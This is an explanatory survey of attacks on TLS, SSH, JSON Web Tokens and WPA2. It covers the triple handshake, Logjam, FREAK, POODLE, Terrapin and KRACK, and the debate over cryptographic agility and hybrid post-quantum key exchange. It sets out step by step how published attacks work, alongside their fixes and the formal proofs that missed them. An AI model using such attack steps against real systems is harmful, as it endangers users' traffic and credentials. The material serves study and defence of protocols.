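RFC 5746 ties each handshake to the previous one on the same connection. *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2014) describes an attack that bypasses this protection by using resumption across two connections.

In the first handshake, the victim's client connects to a server that the attacker runs. This is easy to arrange on the web because a page can make a browser load content from anywhere. The attacker's server connects to the bank at the same time and copies the hello messages across, so both connections have the same two random numbers. It replaces the bank's certificate with its own. The client encrypts a pre-master secret for the attacker, who decrypts it, encrypts it again for the bank and sends it on. Both connections now compute the master secret from the same inputs, so they get the same result. The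 check values still differ, because one handshake record contains the attacker's certificate and the other contains the bank's, so RFC 5746 would stop the attacker from splicing in a renegotiation at this point.

The client later opens a new connection to the attacker's server and resumes the session. The attacker resumes his session with the bank and passes every message between the client and the bank unchanged. A resumption handshake contains no certificates and proves only that both sides know the master secret, which they do. The two connections now have identical handshake records and identical check values.

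The attacker sends the bank a request that needs a client certificate, and the bank starts a renegotiation to obtain one. The attacker relays the messages between the client and the bank unaltered. The client's hello carries the check value from its last handshake, as RFC 5746 requires, and this matches the value the bank expects. The client authenticates with its certificate, and the bank attributes the attacker's earlier request to the client. The attacker does not know the new keys, so he loses access to the connection, but the bank has already received his request.

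Clients and servers could refuse this form of key exchange and use Diffie-Hellman, in which each side sends a public value and computes the shared secret from the other's. Many were still exposed. The server chooses the modulus p, which ought to be prime. If the bank's public value is P, the attacker gives the client the modulus P(P − 1) instead. P raised to any positive power leaves the remainder P when divided by that number:

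Pˣ mod P(P − 1) = P

The client therefore arrives at P whatever secret exponent x it chose. The attacker makes the bank arrive at P too by sending it the base number g in place of the client's public value.

None of the mainstream implementations fully checked whether the modulus was prime, because the check seemed to need too much computation. The elliptic-curve form of Diffie-Hellman had the same weakness in theory, but every implementation that Bhargavan and colleagues tested accepted only well-known curves. Independent teams had omitted the full primality check, which exposed their users, and restricted the curves, which protected them, although the standard required neither.

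For the complete attack, the client must also be willing to use the same certificate with the attacker's server and the bank, and must accept a change in the server's identity during renegotiation. Bhargavan and colleagues tested browsers, web libraries, mail programs and other clients, and the vast majority accepted the change silently. Adam Langley, a Google engineer quoted in The Register (2014), nevertheless told people not to panic, because very few users had client certificates. He said the attack also put at risk protocols that use values from the TLS handshake to prove that a login belongs to a particular connection. Bhargavan and colleagues broke several of these, including Channel ID, which Google had built into Chrome and its own servers.

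Programs that supported the first key exchange had no standard way to stop the two connections from sharing a master secret, so all conforming programs that supported it were vulnerable to that step. Clients could still prevent the final impersonation by refusing to accept a new server identity, and some browser makers quickly made that change. *Attack of the Week* (2014) reports that Apple included a fix in its April 2014 security update.

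The lasting repair is RFC 7627, by Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2015), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension*. It changes the last input to the function, PRF, that computes the master secret:

Before: master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "master secret", client random + server random)

After: master secret = PRF(pre-master secret, "extended master secret", session hash)

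The session hash covers every handshake message from the client's hello to its key-exchange message, including the certificates. Since one connection's hash includes the attacker's certificate and the other's includes the bank's, the two connections get different master secrets and the attack fails at the first handshake. The remote-login protocol SSH already mixed a hash of its key-exchange messages into its keys. The protection works only if both sides support it. If they continue without it, the client must disable renegotiation on a resumed connection.

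### Analysing TLS 1.3 before it was final

The triple handshake attack did not contradict the proofs of TLS's security published before 2014. Most of them left out both resumption and renegotiation, one covered only resumption, and another covered only renegotiation. The proof for miTLS, an implementation written to be verified, covered both but relied on the application to handle a change of identity correctly. When researchers later modelled the two features together, the analysis tool ProVerif reconstructed the attack automatically.

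The designers of TLS 1.3 removed renegotiation, derived the keys from the handshake record and added protection against downgrade attacks. Researchers formally analysed several of the 28 drafts while the text could still change. Formal analysis uses a mathematical proof or a machine-checked search to show whether a model of a protocol has stated security properties. Much of this analysis used three tools.

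Tamarin and ProVerif use symbolic models, which assume perfect encryption. An attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message, but he can intercept, recombine and send messages freely. In Tamarin, the user describes the protocol as a set of rules and states the property it should have, and the tool searches backwards from a violation of that property. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) explains that the search produces either a proof that holds for any number of participants or a concrete attack. The search may also fail to finish, in which case an expert has to guide it. ProVerif translates the protocol into logical statements about what an attacker can learn and uses them to check whether he can learn a secret. It usually needs less guidance, but the translation simplifies the protocol and can produce false alarms.

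CryptoVerif uses a computational model, in which messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any program that runs in reasonable time and may make random choices. A proof limits the attacker's chance of success. *LURK-T* (2025) notes that researchers generally write such proofs by hand. CryptoVerif helps by transforming the protocol in small steps into a version that is clearly secure, and it tracks the advantage each step could give an attacker.

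Cremers, Horvat, Scott and van der Merwe (2016), in *Automated Analysis and Verification of TLS 1.3*, used Tamarin to analyse draft 10 and found that the draft met its main goals. They then added a feature planned by the working group that let a server request a client certificate after the handshake, as renegotiation had done. With this feature, Tamarin found that an attacker could impersonate the client. The attacker holds one session with the client and another with the server, then resumes both, copying the random numbers and the session identifier from one to the other. The two connections have different keys, but the client signs a hash of the handshake messages that omits the Finished messages, so the hash is the same on both. The server therefore accepts a signature that the client made for the attacker.

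This closely resembles the triple handshake attack, and it arose even though the designers knew about that attack. The working group confirmed the finding, and later drafts made the signature cover the server's Finished message too. That message depends on the connection's secrets, so a signature made for one connection is no longer valid on the other. The repair required only an edit to a draft, whereas the flaws of 2009 and 2014 had required new extensions and updates to deployed software.

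*It Takes a Village* (2025) credits formal analysis with a strong influence on the final standard. It describes a Tamarin model of draft 21 that verified the security requirements the draft claimed, and an analysis of draft 18 that included the first machine-checked cryptographic proof of a CryptoVerif model of the protocol. The central properties are that an attacker cannot learn the session keys, that the client is talking to the server it intended, and that old traffic stays secret even if a long-term key leaks later.

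These proofs are about models, so they don't rule out coding mistakes. The Wi-Fi standard WPA2 had a security proof and still had a serious flaw. The models are also incomplete. According to *LURK-T*, one ProVerif model of a TLS 1.3 draft did not consider some encrypted handshake messages. No one has shown for TLS that a symbolic proof implies a computational one.

### The Selfie attack

Drucker and Gueron (2019), in *Selfie*, found a case in the finished standard that the proofs had missed. TLS 1.3 lets two machines authenticate each other with a key they already share, without certificates. Suppose Alice and Bob share such a key and each can act as client or server. Alice opens a connection to Bob, but the attacker redirects her messages to her own server, which has the right key and completes the handshake. The exchange does not have to name Bob, so Alice believes she has reached him when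 she is connected to herself. The attacker does not learn the keys, but Alice might, for instance, think she has stored a backup on Bob's machine when she has written it to her own.

Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, which was following the standard. The proofs they examined were mathematically sound but assumed a tighter link between a shared key and its owners' roles than TLS enforced. The proofs therefore did not cover the case where an operator gave two machines one key for both client and server roles. A separate key for each direction prevents the attack, but only if operators know they need one.

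### Changes to TLS 1.3 since 2024

A proof of TLS 1.3 does not automatically cover later additions. In early 2024 the TLS working group was about to approve an extension called 8773bis, which combines certificates with a key that the two parties share in advance. It stalled because nobody had formally analysed the change, and the group had no policy on which changes needed analysis. Connolly (2024), one of the group's chairs, suggested in *Proposal* that a panel of volunteer experts advise the group. She argued that researchers no longer watched every proposal now that the main design was finished. She also warned that the size of a change was a poor guide to whether it needed a new security model.

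The resulting panel is the Formal Analysis Triage Team, or FATT. According to *TLS FATT*, a set of IETF slides on the process, the working group consults the team soon after adopting a draft. The team may answer that the draft needs no further analysis, that someone can update an existing pen-and-paper proof, or that someone should build a model in a specific tool. If it asks for work, it judges at the working group's last call whether the analysis is sufficient. The team deliberates in private, though its membership is public.

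In September 2024, Rich Salz of Akamai called for the group to start over. He complained that the chairs had set up the panel without acknowledging criticism of the plan, and that the panel's advice could not be traced to individual members. He also asked how the group would persuade people to do the analyses and how long it would delay a feature while waiting for them. An earlier reply on the group's mailing list had pointed out that all the panel's feedback on 8773bis had been there since May.

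*Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (Sardar, 2026) reports mixed results. Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, has a stake in the process because he carries out formal analyses himself and wants better access to the panel. He writes that 8773bis, the draft that prompted the panel's creation, went through with a small change and no formal analysis. The draft appears to be the extension that the IETF published in July 2026 as RFC 9973 (abstract reposted by canory, 2026).

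Formal analysis had a much larger effect on attested TLS, a proposal for a machine to prove during the connection what software it is running. The analysis revealed vulnerabilities, and the IETF moved the problem to a separate working group. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites the analysis as *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a 2026 conference paper. Sardar also mentions a draft on password-based key exchange whose authors seemed ready for a last call, although by May 2026 the chairs had not announced which team member would review it.

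The sharpest dispute Sardar describes concerns ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant key-exchange algorithm. One draft would let TLS use it alone instead of in a hybrid with an elliptic-curve exchange. By Sardar's count, about 25 participants opposed the draft at its most recent last call. An attacker has to break both algorithms to defeat a hybrid, but only ML-KEM to defeat the draft's version. Sardar wants formal analysis to settle the matter. It could confirm that the hybrid works as intended, but it cannot measure how likely ML-KEM is to fail or whether the second algorithm is worth including, and the participants disagree about both.

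If ML-KEM failed, every connection that used it alone would be exposed, even if the programs had been written independently. A hybrid puts the diversity into the specification itself. In July 2026 the IETF also reissued the main standard. Its announcement, *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), lists the TLS 1.2 standard and RFC 7627 among the documents the new text replaces.

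## Downgrade attacks and the dispute over negotiable cryptography

TLS has several versions, and in each the two parties use their hello messages to agree on a set of algorithms, called a cipher suite. This lets a new browser talk to an old server and lets both sides move to a better algorithm without waiting for everyone else. A protocol's ability to switch algorithms this way is called cryptographic agility.

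Negotiation also makes downgrade attacks possible, in which a man in the middle makes two parties use a weaker version or algorithm than the best both support. The hello messages travel before the parties share any keys, so TLS can check them only afterwards, through the Finished messages. The keys for that check come from the algorithms just negotiated. If the attacker can steer the parties to an algorithm he can break before the handshake ends, he can forge the check too. Housley (2015), in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, therefore advises designers to protect the integrity of the negotiation and to consider which algorithm provides that protection. A signature made with the server's long-term key can help, because it does not depend on the negotiated key exchange, but it has to cover the server's choice of suite.

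### Logjam

In the 1990s, United States export rules limited the strength of cryptography in products sold abroad. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 therefore included "export" suites, in which the Diffie-Hellman prime could have at most 512 bits. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many servers kept the suites. By 2015, modern browsers did not accept them. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes Logjam, a 2015 attack that forced browsers to use export-strength keys anyway.

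1. The client offers ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The attacker changes the hello so that it offers only the export version.
2. The server chooses the export version. The attacker changes the reply so that it names the ordinary version.
3. The server sends a 512-bit prime p, a base number g and its public value gᵇ mod p, with a signature. The attacker forwards this message unchanged.
4. The client verifies the signature, which is genuine, and treats the short prime as the server's choice for an ordinary exchange. It replies with its own public value, gᵃ mod p.
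5. The attacker works out the server's secret exponent b, computes the shared secret and the keys, and forges the server's Finished message.

The signature covers the two random numbers, p, g and the server's public value, but not the cipher suite. The message has the same format in both versions, so the client cannot tell which one the server chose. Genuine Finished messages would reveal that the two sides have different records of the handshake, but by then the attacker can forge them.

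Finding b is feasible because most of the computation in the number field sieve, the best known method, depends only on the prime. Adrian and colleagues spent about a week of computing on each of two primes, after which finding an individual exponent took a median of 70 seconds. Browsers normally give up sooner, but they could keep a Firefox connection open indefinitely by sending the browser warning messages. Some servers also reused the same b for hours, which gave an attacker time to find it in advance.

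In scans from March 2015, 8.4 per cent of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains (about 45,100 sites) were vulnerable. Among all HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trusted, the share was 3.4 per cent. The standard allowed every server to generate its own prime, yet 92 per cent of the vulnerable popular sites used one of the two that the researchers had attacked. The more common one was hard-coded in many versions of the Apache web server.

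Stronger primes were also commonly reused. Adrian and colleagues estimated that breaking one 1024-bit prime would let an eavesdropper read traffic to 18 per cent of popular HTTPS sites, and that breaking a second would expose 66 per cent of virtual private networks (VPNs) using the IPsec protocol. They estimated that hardware able to process one such prime per year would cost roughly $13 million. That figure is very uncertain, since their 2015 estimate was hundreds of millions.

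Clients could protect themselves by refusing short primes, and servers by disabling the export suites. Programs that followed the standard were therefore vulnerable by default, but they could avoid the attack and still comply. After the disclosure, the main browser makers rejected short primes, and Google removed this form of Diffie-Hellman from Chrome.

### FREAK and POODLE

FREAK, also from 2015, looks similar but had a different cause. It attacked RSA key exchange, in which the client encrypts a secret with the server's public key. In the export version, the server also sends a signed message containing a temporary 512-bit RSA key. A server must never send that message in an ordinary RSA handshake, but Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) found in *A Messy State of the Union* that several clients accepted it there and replaced the server's strong key with the weak one. An attacker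 could therefore request the export key from the server and pass it to a client that had asked for ordinary RSA.

The researchers factored such keys within hours on rented cloud computers. Many servers reused the same key for days, so an attacker could break it first and use it afterwards. More than a quarter of HTTPS servers still supported the export suite.

The signature in FREAK did not cover the cipher suite either, but a correct client would have rejected the message because it did not belong in that handshake. In Logjam, the client expected that kind of message. FREAK was therefore mainly an implementation error, and diversity gave some protection. The error affected OpenSSL and the libraries from Apple, Microsoft and IBM, which exposed most mobile browsers and many desktop ones. Firefox, which used the NSS library, was not on the researchers' list of vulnerable browsers.

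The standard still made the mistake easier by giving a separate message sequence for each kind of handshake and leaving developers to combine them in one program. Beurdouche and colleagues think careless combination explains why libraries written by separate teams accepted messages in the wrong places. They tested eight TLS libraries and found serious flaws of this general kind in six.

The 2014 POODLE attack depended on a fallback that browser makers had added outside the standard. A server that does not support the version a client offers should reply with an older one, and the Finished messages protect that exchange. Some faulty servers broke off the connection instead, so browsers retried with successively older versions, down to SSL 3.0. Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014) notes that SSL 3.0 was nearly 18 years old and that nearly all browsers still supported it.

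An attacker can imitate a faulty server by blocking each connection attempt until the browser offers SSL 3.0. That last handshake is genuine, and its check values match, because the browser itself announced SSL 3.0 as its highest version. The technical advisory *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) explains how the attacker can then steal a login cookie.

SSL 3.0 commonly encrypts data in 16-byte blocks and adds padding to fill the last one. The final byte gives the padding length, the other padding bytes can have any value, and the integrity check does not cover the padding. The attacker uses a malicious web page to make the browser send requests whose last block is all padding, then replaces that block with a copy of an earlier one that ends in an unknown byte of the cookie. About once in 256 attempts, the copied block decrypts to a valid padding length and the server accepts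 the message, which lets the attacker calculate the unknown byte. The attacker then shifts the cookie by one byte, keeping the request the same length, and repeats the process for the next byte.

The padding flaw was in the SSL 3.0 specification, so it affected every program that implemented these ciphers as specified. The main alternative, RC4, also leaked information, so SSL 3.0 had no secure suite left. But the padding flaw would have mattered much less if browsers had not abandoned the protected version negotiation.

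### How TLS closed the gaps

Möller and colleagues recommended a signal that became RFC 7507, *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015). When a client retries with an older version, it adds a dummy entry to its list of cipher suites. A server that supports a newer version than the one offered must then refuse the connection. An old server ignores the entry and continues the handshake. An attacker cannot delete the entry, because the Finished messages would no longer match and the padding flaw doesn't help him forge them.

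The signal works only if both sides have been updated. In RFC 7507, Moeller and Langley recommend but do not require that clients send it, and they stress that it is no substitute for proper version negotiation. The IETF later made RFC 7507 obsolete with RFC 8996, which withdrew TLS 1.0 and 1.1.

TLS 1.3 fixed the omission behind Logjam. The server signs a hash of the handshake so far, including both hello messages, so its signature covers the suite it chose. An attacker might still try to push two TLS 1.3 programs back to TLS 1.2, which uses the older signature. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but is offered only TLS 1.2 therefore puts a fixed marker in the last eight bytes of its random number, which the older signature covers in a Diffie-Hellman exchange. If a client that offered TLS 1.3 finds the marker, it ends the connection, because someone has altered its hello. The marker does not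 protect connections that use the old RSA key exchange, because the server does not sign its random number there.

### Terrapin

The hash that protected the remote-login protocol SSH from the triple handshake problem does not cover every handshake message. In December 2023 Fabian Bäumer, Marcus Brinkmann and Jörg Schwenk of Ruhr University Bochum published the Terrapin attack, which exploits this omission.

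Each side of an SSH connection counts the packets it sends and receives, starting with the unencrypted ones. The count is never sent, but it goes into the integrity check on each encrypted packet. A man in the middle inserts a harmless "ignore" message before encryption begins, which puts the client's count one ahead of the server's. He then deletes the server's first encrypted packet, so the counts match again and neither side detects the loss.

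The deleted packet often lists optional features that the server supports. Without it, the client may log in with a weaker signature algorithm or leave off a defence against keystroke timing attacks. The attacker can't read the session, so Terrapin is much less serious than Logjam. It works against particular encryption modes, including the popular ChaCha20-Poly1305, and the researchers found that about 77 per cent of SSH servers on the internet supported at least one of them. The flaw lies in how SSH combines ChaCha20-Poly1305 with the packet count, not in ChaCha20-Poly1305 itself.

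Any program that used the affected modes as specified was vulnerable. SSH developers responded with "strict key exchange", which resets the counts when encryption starts and forbids stray messages during the first handshake. It works only if both sides support it. Until they did, administrators could switch to a mode the attack did not affect, such as AES-GCM.

### The dispute over agility

Everyone in this dispute accepts that algorithms fail. Housley tells designers to assume that better computers and attacks will eventually make any algorithm obsolete. He argues that a protocol tied to one algorithm leaves its users with no alternative when that happens, and his example is the first Wi-Fi standard. Its only encryption method was Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), and its designers had built many other details around the chosen algorithm. After researchers showed that WEP was weak, those details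 made an already large replacement effort harder.

Jason Donenfeld took the opposite approach in WireGuard, a VPN protocol he presented in 2017. It has one fixed set of algorithms and nothing to negotiate, so a man in the middle can't push two WireGuard machines to a weaker suite. If somebody breaks one of the algorithms, Donenfeld plans for every user to update to a new version of the protocol. He also kept the program to about 4,000 lines of code, few enough for one person to review.

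Housley grants that a fixed suite makes a protocol simpler and spares administrators decisions they may get wrong. He objects that after a break, people must write a new specification, implement it and deploy it everywhere before anyone is safe. How much this matters depends on who controls the two ends. A company that runs both ends of its VPN can update them over a weekend, but a shop can't update its customers' browsers. Since old and new versions must work side by side for a time on the public internet, replacing versions brings back some negotiation, which the POODLE attack exploited.

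Critics mainly object that every option is something to attack. Logjam and FREAK both needed servers that still accepted export suites, so neither attack could have worked against a protocol without such suites. Housley himself warns that rarely used algorithms can contain undetected bugs.

JSON Web Tokens, which websites use to show that a user has logged in, are a clear example. A token's header names the algorithm that protects it, and one permitted value is "none", which means the token has no signature. In 2015 the researcher Tim McLean reported that several libraries relied on this field to decide how to verify a token. An attacker could write a token that made him an administrator, set the algorithm to "none" and leave out the signature. He could also take a token meant to carry an RSA signature and relabel it as using a shared secret key. Some libraries then checked the forged token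 using the server's public RSA key, which anyone could obtain, as the shared secret.

The standards published that May required token libraries to implement "none" but forbade them to accept it by default. A library that followed both rules was safe unless an application switched the option on, so this was an implementation error, though the specification had made such errors likely. Supporters of agility can reply that the real mistake was using an unverified message to determine how that message should be verified. The IETF's later guidance supports this view, stating that the application should set the acceptable algorithms in advance and the library should reject all others.

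The critics also doubt that people ever remove weak options, and the evidence supports them. TLS 1.1 deprecated the export suites, but a quarter of HTTPS servers still supported one of them in 2015, fifteen years after the legal reason for them had gone. Housley concedes that flawed algorithms stay in use "far too long" because administrators fear cutting somebody off. He recommends keeping the list of required algorithms short, measuring which ones people use, and promptly removing the rest. Browser warnings have given website owners a reason to upgrade, but someone still has to decide when to turn the old algorithm off.

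Agility also helps with only some failures. Housley observes that in most cases the algorithm remains strong and the attack exploits how a protocol uses it, so the protocol has to change. That was true of the renegotiation and triple handshake attacks, and of Logjam's missing signature. Swapping algorithms can even weaken security. After the BEAST attack on TLS, many sites turned off modern algorithms and went back to weaker ones. Agility did help with Terrapin, because SSH administrators could avoid the affected modes while they waited for a new version of the handshake.

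TLS 1.3 takes a middle course by keeping negotiation but limiting the choices. The standard defines five cipher suites, whereas earlier versions had accumulated hundreds of registered ones. It drops the RSA key exchange and replaces server-chosen Diffie-Hellman primes with a list of named groups. Servers can still turn off an algorithm that fails, and the signed handshake makes it much harder for an attacker to force them to use a bad one. This seems the better compromise for the web, where no one controls both ends of a connection. For a small network under one administrator, WireGuard's design is easier to justify.

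### Hybrids and the post-quantum migration

A sufficiently large quantum computer would break RSA and every form of Diffie-Hellman in common use. An attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it once he has such a machine, so protocol designers have started with key exchange. In *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that the migration to quantum-resistant cryptography has to replace all the existing public-key algorithms, whereas earlier migrations replaced a single algorithm. They expect further migrations after it. Housley is one of the paper's eleven authors. NIST reissued the paper with updates in June 2026.

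The history in the paper supports both sides of the dispute. NIST standardised the AES cipher in 2001 but did not disallow its predecessor, Triple DES, until 2024. Researchers found a weakness in the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, and NIST now recommends moving away from it completely by the end of 2030. Barker and colleagues conclude that engineers should plan for replacement from the start. A critic could answer that the old algorithms survived those decades even though TLS could already negotiate which algorithms to use.

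Signatures from new algorithms may also be too large for the space that held the old ones. A signature made with ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, is 2,420 bytes, about six times the size of an RSA signature of comparable strength against ordinary computers. A device with a fixed space for signatures may need replacing even if its protocol has a field for naming the algorithm.

Supporting several algorithms as alternatives does not by itself protect a connection when one of them fails. Suppose each algorithm has a 5 per cent chance of being broken over some period, independently of the others. If a protocol accepts any one of five, the chance that at least one is broken is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. This exposes connections that use the broken algorithm and any that an attacker can cause to use it. If the protocol instead combines two algorithms so that an attacker must break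 both, the chance that both are broken is 0.05², or 0.25 per cent.

Hybrid key exchange works in the second way. In the hybrid that major browsers adopted for TLS 1.3, the client sends a public key for ML-KEM, a post-quantum method, and a public value for the elliptic-curve method X25519. The server responds to both. The two sides obtain one secret from each method, join them and derive the connection's keys from the result. Every conforming program therefore has both defences, no matter how few teams wrote the software.

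The calculation somewhat overstates the security of hybrids, because one quantum computer would break X25519 for everybody and leave only ML-KEM to protect them. Until then, X25519 protects users if ML-KEM proves vulnerable to ordinary computers or its newer code has a bug. A hybrid cannot fix an omission elsewhere in the handshake, such as a signature that doesn't cover the negotiation.

The IETF draft that would let TLS use ML-KEM alone has turned this into a dispute about which options to standardise. Its supporters want a simpler key exchange, with one algorithm to implement and certify, and no second migration when elliptic curves are retired. They can also point to the US National Security Agency's requirements for government systems, which call for ML-KEM and do not require a hybrid. The draft would add an option and keep the hybrid available.

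Daniel J. Bernstein, whose DNS software had randomised its ports years before Kaminsky's attack, is among the most persistent opponents. He designed the curve that X25519 uses, so he has a stake in the dispute, but good evidence supports keeping X25519. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid of X25519 and a post-quantum method called SIKE. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE in 2022 in about an hour on a single processor core, but anyone who had recorded the test traffic still had to break X25519 to read it.

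SIKE's failure is little evidence of how likely ML-KEM is to fail, because ML-KEM has a different mathematical basis and cryptographers have studied it much more. But X25519 offers extra protection and adds only 32 bytes to the client's 1,184-byte ML-KEM key, less than 3 per cent. That makes the hybrid the better default for the public web for now. The case for ML-KEM alone is stronger in closed government networks, where one authority chooses the algorithms at both ends.

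## Key reinstallation attacks on WPA2, a protocol with a security proof

After researchers broke WEP, the first encryption method for Wi-Fi, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) added a new design to its Wi-Fi standard, 802.11. Products that use this design carry the name WPA2. Researchers proved the design's opening handshake secure in 2005, and nobody found an attack on the handshake for 14 years after the design appeared. In October 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, described an attack that became known as KRACK and worked on devices that followed the standard correctly.

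### The four messages

The client (a device joining a protected network) and the access point (usually a router) start with a shared secret called the master key. On a home network, they derive it from the Wi-Fi password. The handshake lets each side prove that it has the master key and gives both a fresh session key.

1. The access point sends a random number. This is the only message without an integrity check.
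2. The client picks a random number of its own and computes the session key from the master key, the two random numbers and the hardware addresses of both devices. It sends its random number with a check value made from the session key.
3. The access point computes the same session key and verifies the check value. It then sends the group key, which protects broadcasts to all clients, encrypted with the session key.
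4. The client confirms that the third message arrived.

Computing a key and installing it are separate steps. A device installs a key when it starts using it to encrypt ordinary traffic. The client installs both keys around the time it sends the fourth message, and the access point installs the session key when that message arrives.

From then on, each device numbers the packets it sends. CCMP, the most widely used encryption method in WPA2, sets the packet number to zero when the device installs the key and adds one before each packet. The key and the packet number together determine a string of bits called a keystream. The device combines the keystream with the packet's contents using XOR (⊕), which gives 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ. The encryption is secure only if the device never uses the same packet number twice with the same key.

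### How the attack resets the packet number

Radio links lose messages, so the access point resends the third message if the fourth does not arrive. Under the standard, the client accepts the resent message, confirms it and installs the same keys again, which resets the packet number to zero.

An attacker can deliberately make a client reinstall its session key. He copies the access point onto another radio channel and relays messages between the two sides. His copy must use the real access point's hardware address, because the session key depends on it. He then blocks the fourth handshake message. The client has already installed its keys and begins sending data in packets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the access point, which has not received the fourth message, sends the third again. The client's protection against replayed handshake messages does not stop this message, because it is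 new and genuine. When the attacker passes it on, the client reinstalls the session key and starts numbering from 1 again. The longer he waits before passing it on, the more packet numbers repeat. On some clients, noise that destroys the fourth message can have the same effect without an attacker.

Suppose the client encrypts two packets, p₁ and p₂, with the same keystream k:

c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k

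The attacker sees c₁ and c₂. Since k ⊕ k = 0, combining them removes the keystream:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

If p₁ is 1010, p₂ is 0011 and k is 0110, the attacker sees 1100 and 0101, and computes 1100 ⊕ 0101 = 1001. If he knows that the first packet was 1010, he can compute the second, 1001 ⊕ 1010 = 0011, without needing the key. Much network traffic is predictable, so he often knows or can guess one of the two packets.

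With CCMP, an attacker can decrypt and replay packets but can't forge them. Vanhoef's December 2017 white paper, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, explains that this is enough to take over a connection to a website without https and insert malicious content. With the two other encryption methods, repeated packet numbers also let an attacker forge packets, in one direction under the older TKIP and in both under GCMP, which uses the same authentication key for both directions. TLS still protects traffic to https sites.

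### What the 2005 proof covered

He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, used a formal logic to write a separate proof for each part of the protocol. For the handshake, they proved that the session key stays secret and that the client and the access point correctly identify each other. The system was still insecure, although both properties hold during the attack. The attacker never learns the session key and cannot forge a handshake message to impersonate either side.

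A separate proof, published by Jakob Jonsson in 2002, covered the encryption in CCMP and assumed that packet numbers do not repeat under one key. Nobody had proved that the handshake met this condition. The handshake proof did not model when a device installs a key, so it could not represent a device installing the same key twice. Vanhoef cites the failure to combine the two proofs as one reason the attack went unnoticed for so long.

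Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, find three simplifications in the earlier model by He and colleagues, each of which would have hidden the attack on its own. The model left out the properties of the encryption. Its only counter was the group key's, which He and colleagues stated always increases, but this is false for devices that follow the standard. The model also represented the handshake as a fixed sequence of messages, without the steps that lead back to an earlier stage. The abstract of their paper states that the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies". Resending a lost message is one such strategy, but the model had no packet number for it to reset.

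The standard made the third omission easier to make. The original WPA2 text included pseudocode for how a client should process handshake messages but did not specify when to process them. A later amendment added a full state diagram, in which the client reinstalls its keys if it receives the third handshake message again.

### Which clients were exposed

Vanhoef's white paper lists results for eleven client configurations. In the table, wpa_supplicant is a Wi-Fi program common on Linux, and "rum" and "iwn" are drivers for different wireless cards.

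| Client | Accepts a repeated third message | Vulnerable in the four-message handshake | Vulnerable in the group key handshake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OS X 10.9.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| macOS Sierra 10.12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| iOS 10.3.1 | No | No | Yes |
| wpa_supplicant 2.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| wpa_supplicant 2.4 and later | Yes | Yes, all-zero key | Yes |
| Android 6.0.1 | Yes | Yes, all-zero key | Yes |
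| OpenBSD 6.1 (rum) | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenBSD 6.1 (iwn) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Windows 7 | No | No | Yes |
| Windows 10 | No | No | Yes |
| MediaTek | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of the eleven clients share code or a developer. Android uses a modified wpa_supplicant, for example, and Microsoft and Apple each appear more than once. Still, clients from several unrelated developers reinstalled the key, as expected if the standard was the cause. Any client that followed the published state diagram was vulnerable. Some clients accepted only encrypted messages once they had a session key, which blocked the simplest version of the attack, but Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around that.

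Windows and iOS escaped the main attack because they violated the standard by rejecting the repeated third message. Violating a standard can be safer than following it, as DNS developers found when they departed from the DNSSEC rules to fix KeyTrap. But neither Microsoft nor Apple seems to have foreseen the danger, because both left the group key open to the same kind of attack.

An access point periodically changes the group key and sends the new one to clients in a separate two-message handshake. If a client does not confirm, the access point sends the key again. A client that reinstalls the key also resets the counter it uses to recognise old broadcasts, so an attacker can replay them. Every client in the table had this weakness. It does much less harm than the main attack because it doesn't let the attacker decrypt the client's own traffic. Vanhoef and Piessens also broke the handshakes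 for moving quickly between access points and for direct links between two clients.

### The all-zero key

Versions 2.4 and 2.5 of wpa_supplicant were more vulnerable than the clients that only repeated packet numbers. After installing the session key, they erased their copy of it from memory. When the third message arrived again, they installed the contents of that memory, an all-zero key. An attacker who knows the key can decrypt the traffic directly, without comparing packets.

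The bug appears to come from a remark in the standard that indirectly suggests clearing the key from memory after installation. This is sensible by itself, because a key that is no longer in memory is harder to steal. But when the program followed the instruction to install the key again, the key had already been cleared, so it installed zeros. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a cryptographer's blog post, blames the implementers. They are partly to blame, because other programs followed the same standard without installing zeros, but they made the mistake by following what the standard suggested.

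A wpa_supplicant developer had found the problem in 2015, and version 2.6 installed the key only the first time the third message arrived. The developers had considered only messages lost to noise, so they did not treat the patch as a security fix or add it to older versions. An attacker could still bypass the patch by sending a forged first message, which has no integrity check, before the repeated third message. Vanhoef found the flawed code in Android 6.0 and later, which half of all Android phones ran in 2017, although he notes that some manufacturers might have used a different version.

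### The repair and its proof

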